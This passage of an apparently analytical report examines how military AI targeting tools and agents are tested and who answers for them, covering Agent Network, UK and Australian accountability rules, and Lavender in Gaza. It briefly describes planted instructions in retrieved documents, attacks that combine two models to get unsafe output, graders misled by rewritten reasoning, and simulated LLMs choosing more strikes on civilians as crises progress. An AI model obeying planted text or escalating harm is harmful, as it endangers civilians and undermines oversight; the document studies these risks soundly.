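The developer knows the system best. Its engineers can inspect the training data, rerun an old version and test a new one the same afternoon, and they have a commercial reason to find faults before the customer does. But the company gets paid when the product passes. It may also lack the classified pictures of enemy vehicles needed for a realistic test, and its staff don't work under the conditions soldiers face, such as fatigue and a failing radio link. The army should demand all the company's results, including the failures, and treat them as evidence from an interested party.

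The programme office understands the mission and can order repairs. It can also decide whether to accept a score below the specification, but someone else must determine that score, because a manager under pressure to deliver may choose the easier test or read a doubtful result generously. The Patriot's history is a warning, since officials who knew about the misclassified tracks left the fault only partly repaired.

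A government tester outside the programme has no stake in the product's success, and it can use secret data and test the system with real troops. It seems the best body to decide whether a weapon or targeting program meets its specification. However, few government testers know modern AI as well as its developers do, and a full trial with soldiers takes months to arrange. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is independent of every programme manager but still works for the Secretary, who cut the office's civilian posts by two thirds with a single memorandum.

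The delay is easier to fix than the other two. The operational test agency could run each update of the classifier against its withheld pictures within a day, and repeat the trial with soldiers only if the kinds of errors changed or the army wanted to use the software somewhere new. The agency would have to keep adding fresh pictures, because a company that receives a score after every update gradually learns what raises its score.

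An outside assessor, such as a university laboratory or a specialist company, could supply the missing expertise and would not depend on the Secretary for promotion. But it would need security clearances and access that both the Pentagon and the supplier can refuse. Its independence would depend on who pays it and who may edit its report. The Institute for Defense Analyses shows that the arrangement can work. It supported the Director with staff who had access to the test data, but the Secretary could end that role by stopping its contract.

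CNAS argues that no single part of the military can make AI safe and that the effort has to span a system's whole life. The work does have to be shared, but someone still has to decide whether the system passes. If four bodies each contribute evidence and none has to sign a statement that the classifier met its specification, an investigator will struggle to establish who was wrong.

AI companies began to admit outside assessors in late 2026, but there is no public evidence that any of these assessors has examined a military use. In October Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* its agreements with METR and three other groups. Each group works within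 a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential information from what the group publishes.

An assessor inside an AI company can study how a general model behaves and how well the company's safeguards work. The Pentagon's testers have to judge that model after a contractor has connected it to drone video, a map and a list of targets, and after an officer has begun to rely on it. A company's assessor could warn the army that a model tends to sound more certain than it should, but the army would still need a trial with its own officers to learn whether they notice when it does.

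## What tests can show about AI agents in command and control

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a group of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence feeds and military networks and present commanders with options within seconds. An agent picks its own sources and tools as it works, unlike the army's vehicle classifier, which does the same thing to each picture. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with three regional commands. Companies involved include Palantir, which also supplies the Maven targeting system, and Lumbra, a newcomer led by military veterans and intelligence professionals.

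In its January strategy, the Department of War described Agent Network as support for everything from planning a campaign to executing a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but it set no pass mark there. It also stated that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. If so, Agent Network is a decision-support system and probably does not need the senior review for autonomous weapons, which leaves testing as the main check before use.

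### The arithmetic for a system that stays the same

A fixed program is a simpler first example than an agent. Suppose the navy buys one that names the type of ship behind a radar track, and wants to show that it fails in under 1 per cent of uses. How many test runs would testers need, if none of them produced a failure?

If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, each run would succeed with probability 0.99, and n independent runs would all succeed with probability 0.99ⁿ. The testers want such a program to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every run, so they need 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 runs. Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a program with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 runs.

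If one run fails, showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 473 runs. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs with no failures. Even a 1 per cent failure rate can mean many failures. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign within weeks. A tool that failed in 1 per cent of 13,000 uses would fail 130 times.

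The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that the test conditions match those of use, and that the program stays the same. Suppose the testers reach 300 runs by repeating 30 scenarios ten times each, and the program always does the same thing in the same scenario. They have only 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent. Or suppose the program never fails in calm conditions but fails in 20 per cent of cases when an enemy is jamming the radar. If a fifth of real use takes place under jamming, the overall failure rate is 4 per cent, but 299 calm trials would not reveal it. If engineers replace the program, the count of successful trials restarts at zero unless they can show that the old results still apply.

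A careful tester can deal with most of this for the army's classifier by freezing the version, collecting new pictures and flying the drone in fog. Each of these steps is harder with an agent.

### Twenty steps and a memory

Suppose an agent takes twenty steps to answer a commander's question, such as choosing an archive, searching it, translating a report and comparing two positions. If each step is 99 per cent reliable and independent of the others, all twenty succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one answer in five depends on at least one faulty step. For all twenty to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to be about 99.95 per cent reliable, and showing that would take almost 6,000 trials of every step without a failure.

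The 82 per cent figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because each step starts from the output of the one before. If the faults all fall in the same few runs, as many as 99 per cent of runs could be fault-free. If no two faults fall in the same run, only 80 per cent are. A good agent may also find and correct a step-six mistake when it reaches step nine. Scores for single steps therefore cannot show how well the whole chain works, so testers have to run all of it with the real tools connected.

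Memory causes a different problem, because what an agent stores after testing can change how it behaves. Testers can wipe its notes before handing it over, but a week later it may hold hundreds of reports, some corrections from officers and its own guesses. Although the software is the same, the agent in use is no longer the one they tested. The unit could wipe the memory every night, but then the agent could not follow a campaign from one day to the next.

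An agent's behaviour can also change within a single run. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions turn by turn. The average civilian casualty score of their choices rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models also differed widely, with LLaMA-3.1 choosing an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini-2.5 choosing 0.90. These models are now old, and Drinkall did not test any system adapted for military use, so the results don't show how Agent Network would behave. Human planners might also accept more harm as a crisis worsens. But a tester who stopped after the opening turns would have missed the rise, and an office that switched between these two models would have changed how often its system proposed strikes on civilian targets.

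### Eight assumptions in ordinary testing

Testers assume more than independence, matching conditions and stability. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight assumptions by examining what 240 test practices presuppose about the system under test. The practices come from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. The paper groups the assumptions into four clusters (specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability) and argues that agents weaken all eight. It illustrates the assumptions with five imagined command systems.

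Specifiability means that testers can describe in advance what the system may do, what inputs it will receive and what it will connect to. Testers cannot try every case, so they group similar cases and try one from each group. One of the imagined agents recommends how to move units around a theatre of war. It proposes sending a maintenance unit from one support area to another and, an hour before the main attack begins, reassigning the unit that screens it. Both are unit reassignments on paper, so a tester might group them and try only the harmless maintenance move.

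The inputs are just as hard to list, because an agent fetches many of them itself. A retrieved document may contain a planted instruction that the model treats as an order, and a filter that checks only the document's format will not catch the instruction.

Stability means that test results still hold from one run to the next and from one month to the next. Another hypothetical agent maintains a shared map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When the watch changes, the new officer inherits the map and can't tell which marks are sightings and which are conclusions the agent drew from earlier sightings. The software version hasn't changed since the test, so nothing in the navy's procedures would prompt a retest.

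The agent's goals may shift too. Richard and colleagues describe a system that passes priorities between levels of command and reorders them as the situation changes. The system might reorder them because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the new list would look the same in both cases.

Composability means that parts that work well alone also work well together. A planning agent, for example, might assign supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents and merge their answers. Each answer may be sound by itself but assume a different timetable or different positions for the same troops. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts when they talked to one another, but now software merges the answers. Richard and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which each of two models complied with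 less than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it is a good reason for tests to include attacks on the assembled system and not just its components.

Supervisability means that a person can understand the system, notice trouble and step in before harm follows. The agent that reallocates units sends recommendations as fast as events change, regardless of how many officers are available to review them. Officers will approve more recommendations if the agent is usually right, but also if they have stopped reading them, so a high approval rate could mean either. Richard and colleagues do not measure supervision, because that requires experiments on people, which their 240 practices do not cover.

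### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

In an assurance case, an argument links the evidence to the claims. It must include reasons to expect test results to hold for the system in the field. For the navy's ship program, the claim would be a failure rate under 1 per cent at sea, and the evidence would be 299 trials without a failure. The argument would be that the navy will deploy the version that was tested, that the trials were independent, and that they covered the weather, traffic and jamming the fleet expects.

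Richard and colleagues find that the weak point for agents is the argument connecting test results to claims. A programme office can write sensible claims and collect real results, and still have no good reason to think that the agent in the headquarters will behave like the agent in the test. The file would look complete, and an official who counted the tests without asking why they predict the agent's behaviour would approve it.

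In US Air Force trials in autumn 2025, tools from six companies competed with American, Canadian and British personnel to write plans for unfamiliar military problems. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that judges found 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable, against 48 per cent of the humans', and that the people took about 19 minutes while the tools took under one. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

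The evidence is impressive, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons to be cautious about concluding that the tool plans twice as well as an officer. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone used unclassified stand-ins for the real networks and data. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing so that its software could process them, and there may be no time for that in a war.

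The tools in the previous round produced ten plans in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), but some plans in that round had the wrong sensor for the weather. Henley explains that the simulation in the later round could not fully include weather, so staff had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The score of 97 per cent therefore gives little assurance that the companies had fixed the earlier fault.

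Henley also gives the percentages without the number of plans they are based on. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent if 32 of 33 plans were viable, but only about 5 per cent if 291 of 300 were. The Air Force did acknowledge the tools' limits. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that writing options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can execute.

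Richard and colleagues are right about the argument, but their survey of methods suggests the evidence has problems too. An agent's run may contain hundreds of actions, so testers increasingly ask another language model to grade it. In the first benchmark of such graders that used expert annotations, none did well on every kind of task. In another study, when researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, the graders' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence the agent's output could exploit that weakness. Richard and colleagues would use these graders to decide which runs a person should examine, not to certify a system.

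### Narrower claims

They think no existing method can support a claim as broad as "Agent Network gives commanders reliable options", but that narrower claims could be supported if the methods mature. They list ten of these: three about specifiability, three about stability and four about composability.

The most useful approach is to limit the agent's mission. Makers of self-driving cars declare the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car, then test it across that range. The navy could do the same for the agent that maintains its map. It might claim that in one stretch of sea, using six named sources and only giving advice, the agent places ships within two miles of their true position in 99 reports out of 100. Testers can check that claim against a sample of reports. It is harder to support than the car maker's claim because an enemy would deliberately look for conditions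 the navy had left out.

Tests can also examine how the agent reached its answer. Suppose it gives the right position for a ship, but only because it copied yesterday's report and the ship had not moved. Its answer will be wrong as soon as the ship sails. A tester can find this flaw by checking the record of each search and calculation, but not by marking the final answer alone.

Engineers can also put some limits into a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It could block any order that moves a screening unit without an officer's approval, or any strike option within 500 metres of a hospital on a protected list. Testers can check these rules thoroughly because they do not depend on how the agent reasons. But the list has to be accurate, and nobody can write "respect the commander's intent" as such a rule.

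To measure stability, testers would give the agent the same task many times with the same software, tools and starting memory, and record how much the results vary. Two headquarters that use the imagined planning agent on the same problem may get different plans even if neither has made a mistake. Once testers know the normal spread, they can recognise a change that falls outside it, try to trace it to a particular memory or source, and correct it. Correction is hard because, if an officer learns that a report was false, someone has to remove it from the agent's memory and from every summary and subagent that relied on it before the next decision. Richard and colleagues find that this is often difficult with current designs.

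Testers would plant known errors in the messages between agents on a team and track how far each error spreads. They would also retest the whole team whenever an agent joined or left. If every agent runs on the same underlying model, all of them may make the same mistake at once, so the buyer has a reason to use more than one supplier.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Some of this evidence can come only from real use, because nothing else fills the agent's memory. Richard and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after the system enters service. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed, give it a sample of the questions the working agent receives, and compare the two sets of answers. If the answers start to differ, the memory has changed the agent's behaviour. Someone then has to keep deciding whether the system should stay in service.

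Where no test can supply the evidence, one proposal is to manage the remaining uncertainty by setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the uncertainty. Regulators in other fields do similar things. American medical-device rules, for example, let a manufacturer agree in advance with the regulator which changes it may make to a product without a new review.

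Under an approval for the navy's agent, the test results might hold until 30 June. They would lapse earlier if the supplier changed the model, if anyone connected a new source, or if more than three in 100 sampled answers differed materially from the frozen copy's. Once the results lapsed, the agent could still summarise reports but could not propose targets until a named captain signed a new decision. These numbers are invented. Richard and colleagues call choosing such thresholds a main unsolved problem.

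An expiry date on the approval for automatic mode might have helped with Patriot. Testers had reported the misclassified tracks years before the 2003 war, but no one had to decide by a set date whether the batteries could keep using that mode. If the approval had expired, an official would have had to renew it in writing with the test report in the file.

This arrangement changes what the developer and the government owe each other. Once a system is in service, the developer may no longer know it best, because the most useful evidence is in classified records of real operations, which the developer may not be allowed to see. Stanley made a related point to Congress, saying that industry brings talent and innovation, while the department brings operational data and the ability to test in live environments. But a military tester who notices a change may need the developer's engineers to explain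 it. The contract would therefore have to continue after delivery and require detailed logs and help with diagnosis. It would also have to let the government keep the frozen copy, which a supplier that runs the model on its own computers might prefer to retire.

The government's test agency should decide when the test evidence expires, since the developer and the programme office both have reasons to want a later date. A commander in the middle of a campaign may have good grounds to keep using the agent after that date, but should have to sign for the decision so that an investigator can later see who made it and what they knew.

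Current policy works against this. The January strategy's 30-day deadline for new models leaves little time for testing. Running 299 trials like the Air Force's, in which officers worked on one-hour problems, would take one team 37 eight-hour days, longer than the deadline allows. Four teams could finish in two working weeks, if the Pentagon had enough people. The Department of War also intends to fund AI projects mainly according to their use and their effect on missions, so an office that suspended an agent because its evidence had lapsed would reduce its own usage figures.

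The number of agents is also a problem. Stanley reported that the department's general AI platform had deployed more than 60,000. Many do office work, such as looking up regulations, and need no named owner. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official outside the project says that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The article also quotes Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, who has watched agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon and worries about a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". The Pentagon would have to reserve expiry dates and named owners for agents that can contribute to someone's death, so it would first have to identify those agents.

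### The cost of waiting

People die while testers gather evidence. Suppose that officers make a serious mistake in 5 per cent of their plans and an agent makes one in 1 per cent. A command that writes 1,000 plans a month would make 40 avoidable mistakes for every month it waited to use the agent. A fair test compares the agent with the tired staff it would assist, not with perfection. That standard also requires less evidence. Testers need 59 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with 299 to show that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

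This is a good objection to a rule that nobody may use an agent until every question has an answer, but a poor reason to skip the 59 trials. If the agent fails in 8 per cent of plans, a command that adopts it a month early makes 30 additional mistakes, and more if the agent's speed leads the command to write more plans. Stanley told Congress that the question about AI in the Iran campaign was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. As evidence, his statement gives the number of targets struck, the number of users and the time saved, but no error rate. An army can strike 13,000 targets quickly without knowing how many were the wrong ones. Delay mostly endangers the army's own troops, while a hasty approval may mostly endanger civilians, who have no say in the timetable.

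Richard and colleagues include fielding in stages among the ways to gather evidence, and do not ask commanders to wait until the evidence is complete. Agent Network could start by summarising reports, then track supplies, and propose targets only after its record in the easier jobs had been checked against what happened. This order would bring most of the saving in staff time early and leave the riskiest use until last. Each stage would still need its own tests, because success with supplies would not by itself show that the agent was good at finding targets.

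A defender of the Pentagon could also reply that the critics have not seen its best work. Richard and colleagues reviewed only public documents, supplemented by about a dozen interviews with people they knew, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. They inferred how agents affect test methods from how both work, without running an operational test, and many of the remedies they discuss have never been tried in a command post. Their review therefore cannot establish that Agent Network is unsafe or badly tested. But the Pentagon could let cleared testers examine its assurance case and tell Congress whether it is sound, without publishing the evidence.

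## British and Australian rules that name an accountable officer

Britain and Australia have both tried to settle who answers for a military AI system before anything goes wrong. The British rules are more detailed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to weapons and to software that only advises, so it covers the target lists that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

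Part 1 contains the rules, using "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice. A cover note calls them an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to comply were still being developed. A team that cannot yet comply has to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026, but no later version of Part 1 appears to be public. The *Supporting Resources* page for a set of cards on military AI ethics lists a Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk.

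### Senior officers and risk ratings

Each major branch of the ministry, such as the Army or the buying organisation Defence Equipment and Support, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that every AI project in the branch has suitable checks. Leaders of medium-risk and high-risk projects must tell the officer about them. Each year, the branch's board must send a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants.

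A project's risk rating, which combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood, determines who must approve it. The branch handles minor and moderate risks and may delegate them down. Major risks go to a ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses.

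The weakness of this system is that the rating measures only the risk that remains when all safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose a program wrongly flags 40 civilian vehicles a month, and its developers expect the officers who review the flags to catch 36 of them. The rating then reflects four mistakes a month. If tired officers catch only 20, there are 20 mistakes a month, five times as many, and a branch may have approved a project that should have gone to the top of the ministry. The Army should measure how many false flags its officers catch before anyone rates the risk.

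### A target-recognition product, step by step

Suppose a company offers a program that marks armoured vehicles in drone video so that artillery can fire at them. The company built it on another firm's model. Defence Equipment and Support runs the purchase, and the Army will use the program.

The project team begins by identifying its senior officer, taking legal advice and assessing the ethical risk. It must list the people the program could affect, including civilians near a target, and state who will be responsible for its use. Part 1 of JSP 936 does not specify who signs the risk rating. If the rating is "severe", the Second Permanent Under Secretary must approve the project. The evidence at this stage is the risk assessment, the planned safeguards and the advice of qualified staff. The file should also explain why the Army needs AI rather than an existing method.

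The team then negotiates the contract, which must require the company to show that it has the people, processes and experience for work this dangerous. The origin of all training and test data must be on record, including any data the ministry supplied. The company must also give compelling reasons why the borrowed model does not undermine confidence in the product. If the program comes from abroad, the senior officer or a delegate must be satisfied that it meets British policy, based partly on a statement of ethical assurance.

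A separate team then verifies the program, using data kept apart from the training data. The tests must cover the full range of conditions the program is meant for, including the edges, and show that it behaves safely outside that range. For this program, the edges might include dusk, snow and burnt-out tanks. The official who owns the risk judges whether the evidence is good enough.

The ministry sets no general pass mark. Each project must define its own performance targets, and where AI replaces human judgement, the team may argue that the program is no riskier than the people it replaces. That is slightly weaker than Simpson and Müller's first test, which requires civilians to face less risk than before. Part 1 also does not require the verification team to work for the government, as an American operational test agency does, so the team could be another department of the same company.

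Defence Equipment and Support then hands the program to the Army. Defence Equipment and Support's senior officer must ensure that the Army has proper arrangements for accountability, and the Army's senior officer must "understand and accept the risk of using the product". This is the closest the rules come to requiring a senior officer's personal signature. The program must come with a record of its known errors, weaknesses and underlying assumptions.

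Once a program is in service, the Army must monitor it and the conditions it works in. After each update, testers must check the old abilities as well as the new ones. An expert should check any output that feeds into a risky decision. If the Army starts using the program in a new way, it must review who controls the program and who answers for it. If the program's behaviour becomes unacceptable, the Army must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it, but Part 1 does not specify who orders the withdrawal.

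A parliamentary question in October 2025 concerned the merits of including requirements for transparency, testing and accountability in private AI contracts. In *Defence*, his written answer as a defence minister, Pollard (2025) replied that systems bought from outside must already meet the same standards, with the same level of assurance, as those developed inside the ministry. He added that the ministry would use Britain's market of independent assurance firms, but he did not assess the merits of the contract requirements. Equal standards are right in principle, but they are harder to enforce on a product whose training data and failed versions belong to someone else. The ministry concedes in JSP 936 that its teams may need extra capacity to compensate for gaps in a supplier's evidence.

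### The senior officers' first year

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes what the senior officers did in just under a year. Seventeen organisations had nominated such an officer, including the three armed services, the nuclear weapons establishment and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority said they were not yet using AI. Some had appointed more junior officers in individual units to report incidents and pass on guidance, an approach the ministry considers successful.

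The ministry describes its progress as being at a "formative stage". Finding enough qualified people was the greatest difficulty across all the officers' statements. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms. The ministry warned that organisations with little AI experience might duplicate each other's work and frustrate suppliers.

The report covers processes much more fully than results. It does not give the number of systems at each risk rating, or any case in which a senior officer refused or withdrew a system. Such cases may be secret, or there may have been none. The ministry calls the officers' role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". It explains that they are not developers, testers or certifiers, and are not responsible for the assurance of individual systems.

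That description is hard to reconcile with the handover. The Army's senior officer must understand and accept the risk of the target-recognition program but isn't responsible for finding out whether it works. Senior people routinely accept risks on other people's advice, and a general isn't expected to inspect training data. But the arrangement is safe only if the advisers are competent and the general can refuse to accept the risk. The officers' statements give reason to doubt that there are enough competent advisers.

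A freedom-of-information request has since shown that the ministry leaves staff to verify AI-generated information themselves, Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. This may not breach JSP 936, which exempts common office tools where the risk is low and makes users responsible for checking the output. For products within its scope, however, staff must disclose that they used AI, and the ministry will struggle to tell whether they do without a central record. Among outside critics, Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, points to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for firmer limits as a new government pushes ahead.

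### Can the ministry judge what it buys?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) that the ministry often cannot apply its assurance rules properly when it makes a purchase, because it lacks buyers who understand the technology. The paper cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry that found AI expertise had little influence on buying decisions. In the target-recognition program, for example, a buyer who has never heard of training data leaking into a test would have no reason to ask the company about it.

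The ministry is also buying faster. Contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years to award, which was too long for software. Since April 2026, software and AI have had a three-month procurement route. But an inexperienced buyer has only those three months to learn what to ask, while a company can spend years beforehand preparing its sales evidence.

CSIS makes six recommendations. It calls for basic AI training for all procurement officers and specialist training for those who handle riskier purchases, a common vocabulary for comparing products, and permanent facilities for testing them. It also proposes standard contract clauses on data and model rights, funded monitoring throughout a system's life, and a market in assurance, in which independent firms test other firms' AI.

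The ministry's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot of an "AI Model Arena" with the British company Advai in November 2025, according to *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Arena compares models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports in *AI in defence* that it went live in March 2026. CSIS wants the Arena to have secure funding and a direct link to the monitoring of systems in service, so that a system is evaluated again if its performance drops below its original test results.

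For the assurance market, the Defence AI Centre would first publish the minimum evidence required at each of the five risk ratings. Firms could then earn a civilian certificate and add a military one, much as many defence suppliers already need a basic cybersecurity certificate. The ministry would hire these firms directly to test systems, validate models and monitor them after delivery, independently of their makers.

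This is a sensible way to get scarce skills quickly, but the ministry would still need people who can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. An assessor that hopes for another contract may also adjust its findings to please the customer, especially one in a hurry. The published minimums would help with both problems, because an outsider could check the assessor's work against them.

### Australia's Accountable Officers

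The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) carries a 2025 copyright date, but Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) covered its release in March. The policy filled a gap left by the government's first general policy on its own use of AI, which had exempted defence, as Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*.

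The Australian policy requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to be "specifically accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions". Accountability cannot pass to a technology, and officers who delegate a task remain accountable for it. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are people who manage or sponsor a military capability, or who have authority over its design.

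The Accountable Officer changes as a system moves from purchase into service, and the department requires a record of each transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them to the successor. This information must include how people are supposed to control the system. Earlier officers remain accountable for their own decisions.

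These rules would have helped in the case of the grain lorry. If the officer who bought the classifier knew that every test picture came from a slanted camera, the transfer record should have included that limit. An investigator could then see whether the buyer had left it out or the unit had ignored it. But if the company had concealed the limit from the buyer, the record would be wrong even if the buyer had filled it in completely. The Australian policy requires robust testing but does not set out what suppliers must prove, and it has no equivalent of the British table that assigns riskier systems to more senior people.

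Australia names a capability manager, who works close to the system and can probably change its budget, training or timetable, but who also wants it to succeed, much as an American programme manager does. Britain names a senior officer who is responsible for a whole organisation's AI. That officer has less at stake in any one product but may know little about it. Neither country requires the named officer to be independent of the organisation that wants the system.

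### Knowledge, power and the contract

Naming an officer is useful even if that officer lacks technical expertise, because someone who expects to have to explain a decision has a reason to ask questions before making it. It also gives a family or a parliamentary committee a starting point for inquiries. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum that can question the officer and pass judgement. The British officers' organisations report upwards within the ministry, which publishes a summary but not the officers' names. Australia's policy lists parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and an intelligence watchdog as outside overseers, but gives none of them a new role in examining a particular AI system. Neither country's rules set a penalty for accepting a system on poor evidence.

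To do the job, the officer also needs advisers who do not work for the supplier, the authority to refuse or suspend a system, and access to the test results, including failures. An officer who has none of these and signs anyway may become a moral crumple zone, a role that usually falls to someone of lower rank. Australia's record of transfers offers some protection because it can show what the officer was told. Britain's requirement to understand a risk before accepting it gives the officer grounds to refuse. Neither protection helps much if the supplier holds the important evidence and the contract lets it refuse to share it.

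For this reason, Goussac and Boulanin treat procurement as a means of control. They argue that governments must ask whether they need an AI system at all, keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each buying decision. A government can carry out these duties when it writes the specification and the contract, which settle what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who bears which risks. Goussac and Boulanin also want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test methods.

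They see some promise in faster procurement. If buyers and suppliers talk earlier, a buyer can learn that a simpler product would do. If the ministry buys in short stages, it can name someone to answer for each one. But they warn that early talks can also let companies shape the military's requirements, and that hurried stages can spread responsibility among many people. Britain's 2024 procurement reform limited digital programmes to three years without explaining how its commitments on responsible AI would fit in.

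Contracts are the weak point in the British rules. Under JSP 936 they "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models, which is only a recommendation. The ministry therefore has a right of access only if it has negotiated one, although CSIS refers at one point to a "right of access" under JSP 936. The ministry's standard terms do not fill the gap, because they deal with patents, designs and technical documents and were not written for training data or model weights, the numbers that a model learns.

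CSIS also proposes that contracts specify which events, such as falling accuracy or incident reports, prompt a decision on retraining, and name the person who decides. The Responsible AI Senior Officer would make routine decisions. This would give the officer real power over a system in service, but it would also make a role that the ministry calls non-technical partly technical. The officer would need a permanent staff, which many of the British organisations do not yet have.

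Defence Equipment and Support agrees what the company must disclose before the Army's senior officer has to accept the target-recognition program. If the contract gives no access to the training data, the officer cannot easily get that evidence later and must either refuse the program or accept it without the evidence. The officer should therefore have to approve the terms on data, testing and updates before the ministry signs the contract.

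## Whether human approval works as a check: Lavender and an experiment with cadets

A senior officer who accepts a targeting program still relies on junior people to approve each target it proposes. Most rules on military AI treat that approval as the safeguard and hold the person who gives it accountable. This is fair only if that person can catch the machine's mistakes. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries could have held fire, but they believed the wrong information. More recent evidence comes from Israeli soldiers who chose targets in Gaza and from an experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

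### Lavender as its users describe it

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) uses accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers to describe how the Israeli army picked people to kill in the first weeks of the war. After Hamas-led groups killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior ones, so it used software to find them.

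Lavender was trained on records of known militants and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, lists factors that raised a rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers. The army set a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 names. One officer told Abraham that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked at a lower threshold. At lower thresholds, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

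About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers said, they no longer had to examine the evidence behind a name. One spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human". His check would show if a militant's wife was using the militant's phone, but not if his brother was.

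The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

The denial about prediction is hard to believe. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's scores to the Post. The statement about directives and the officers' accounts could both be true, since soldiers do not always follow written rules.

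### Haste and thresholds

According to the Post, vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Analysts had needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation.

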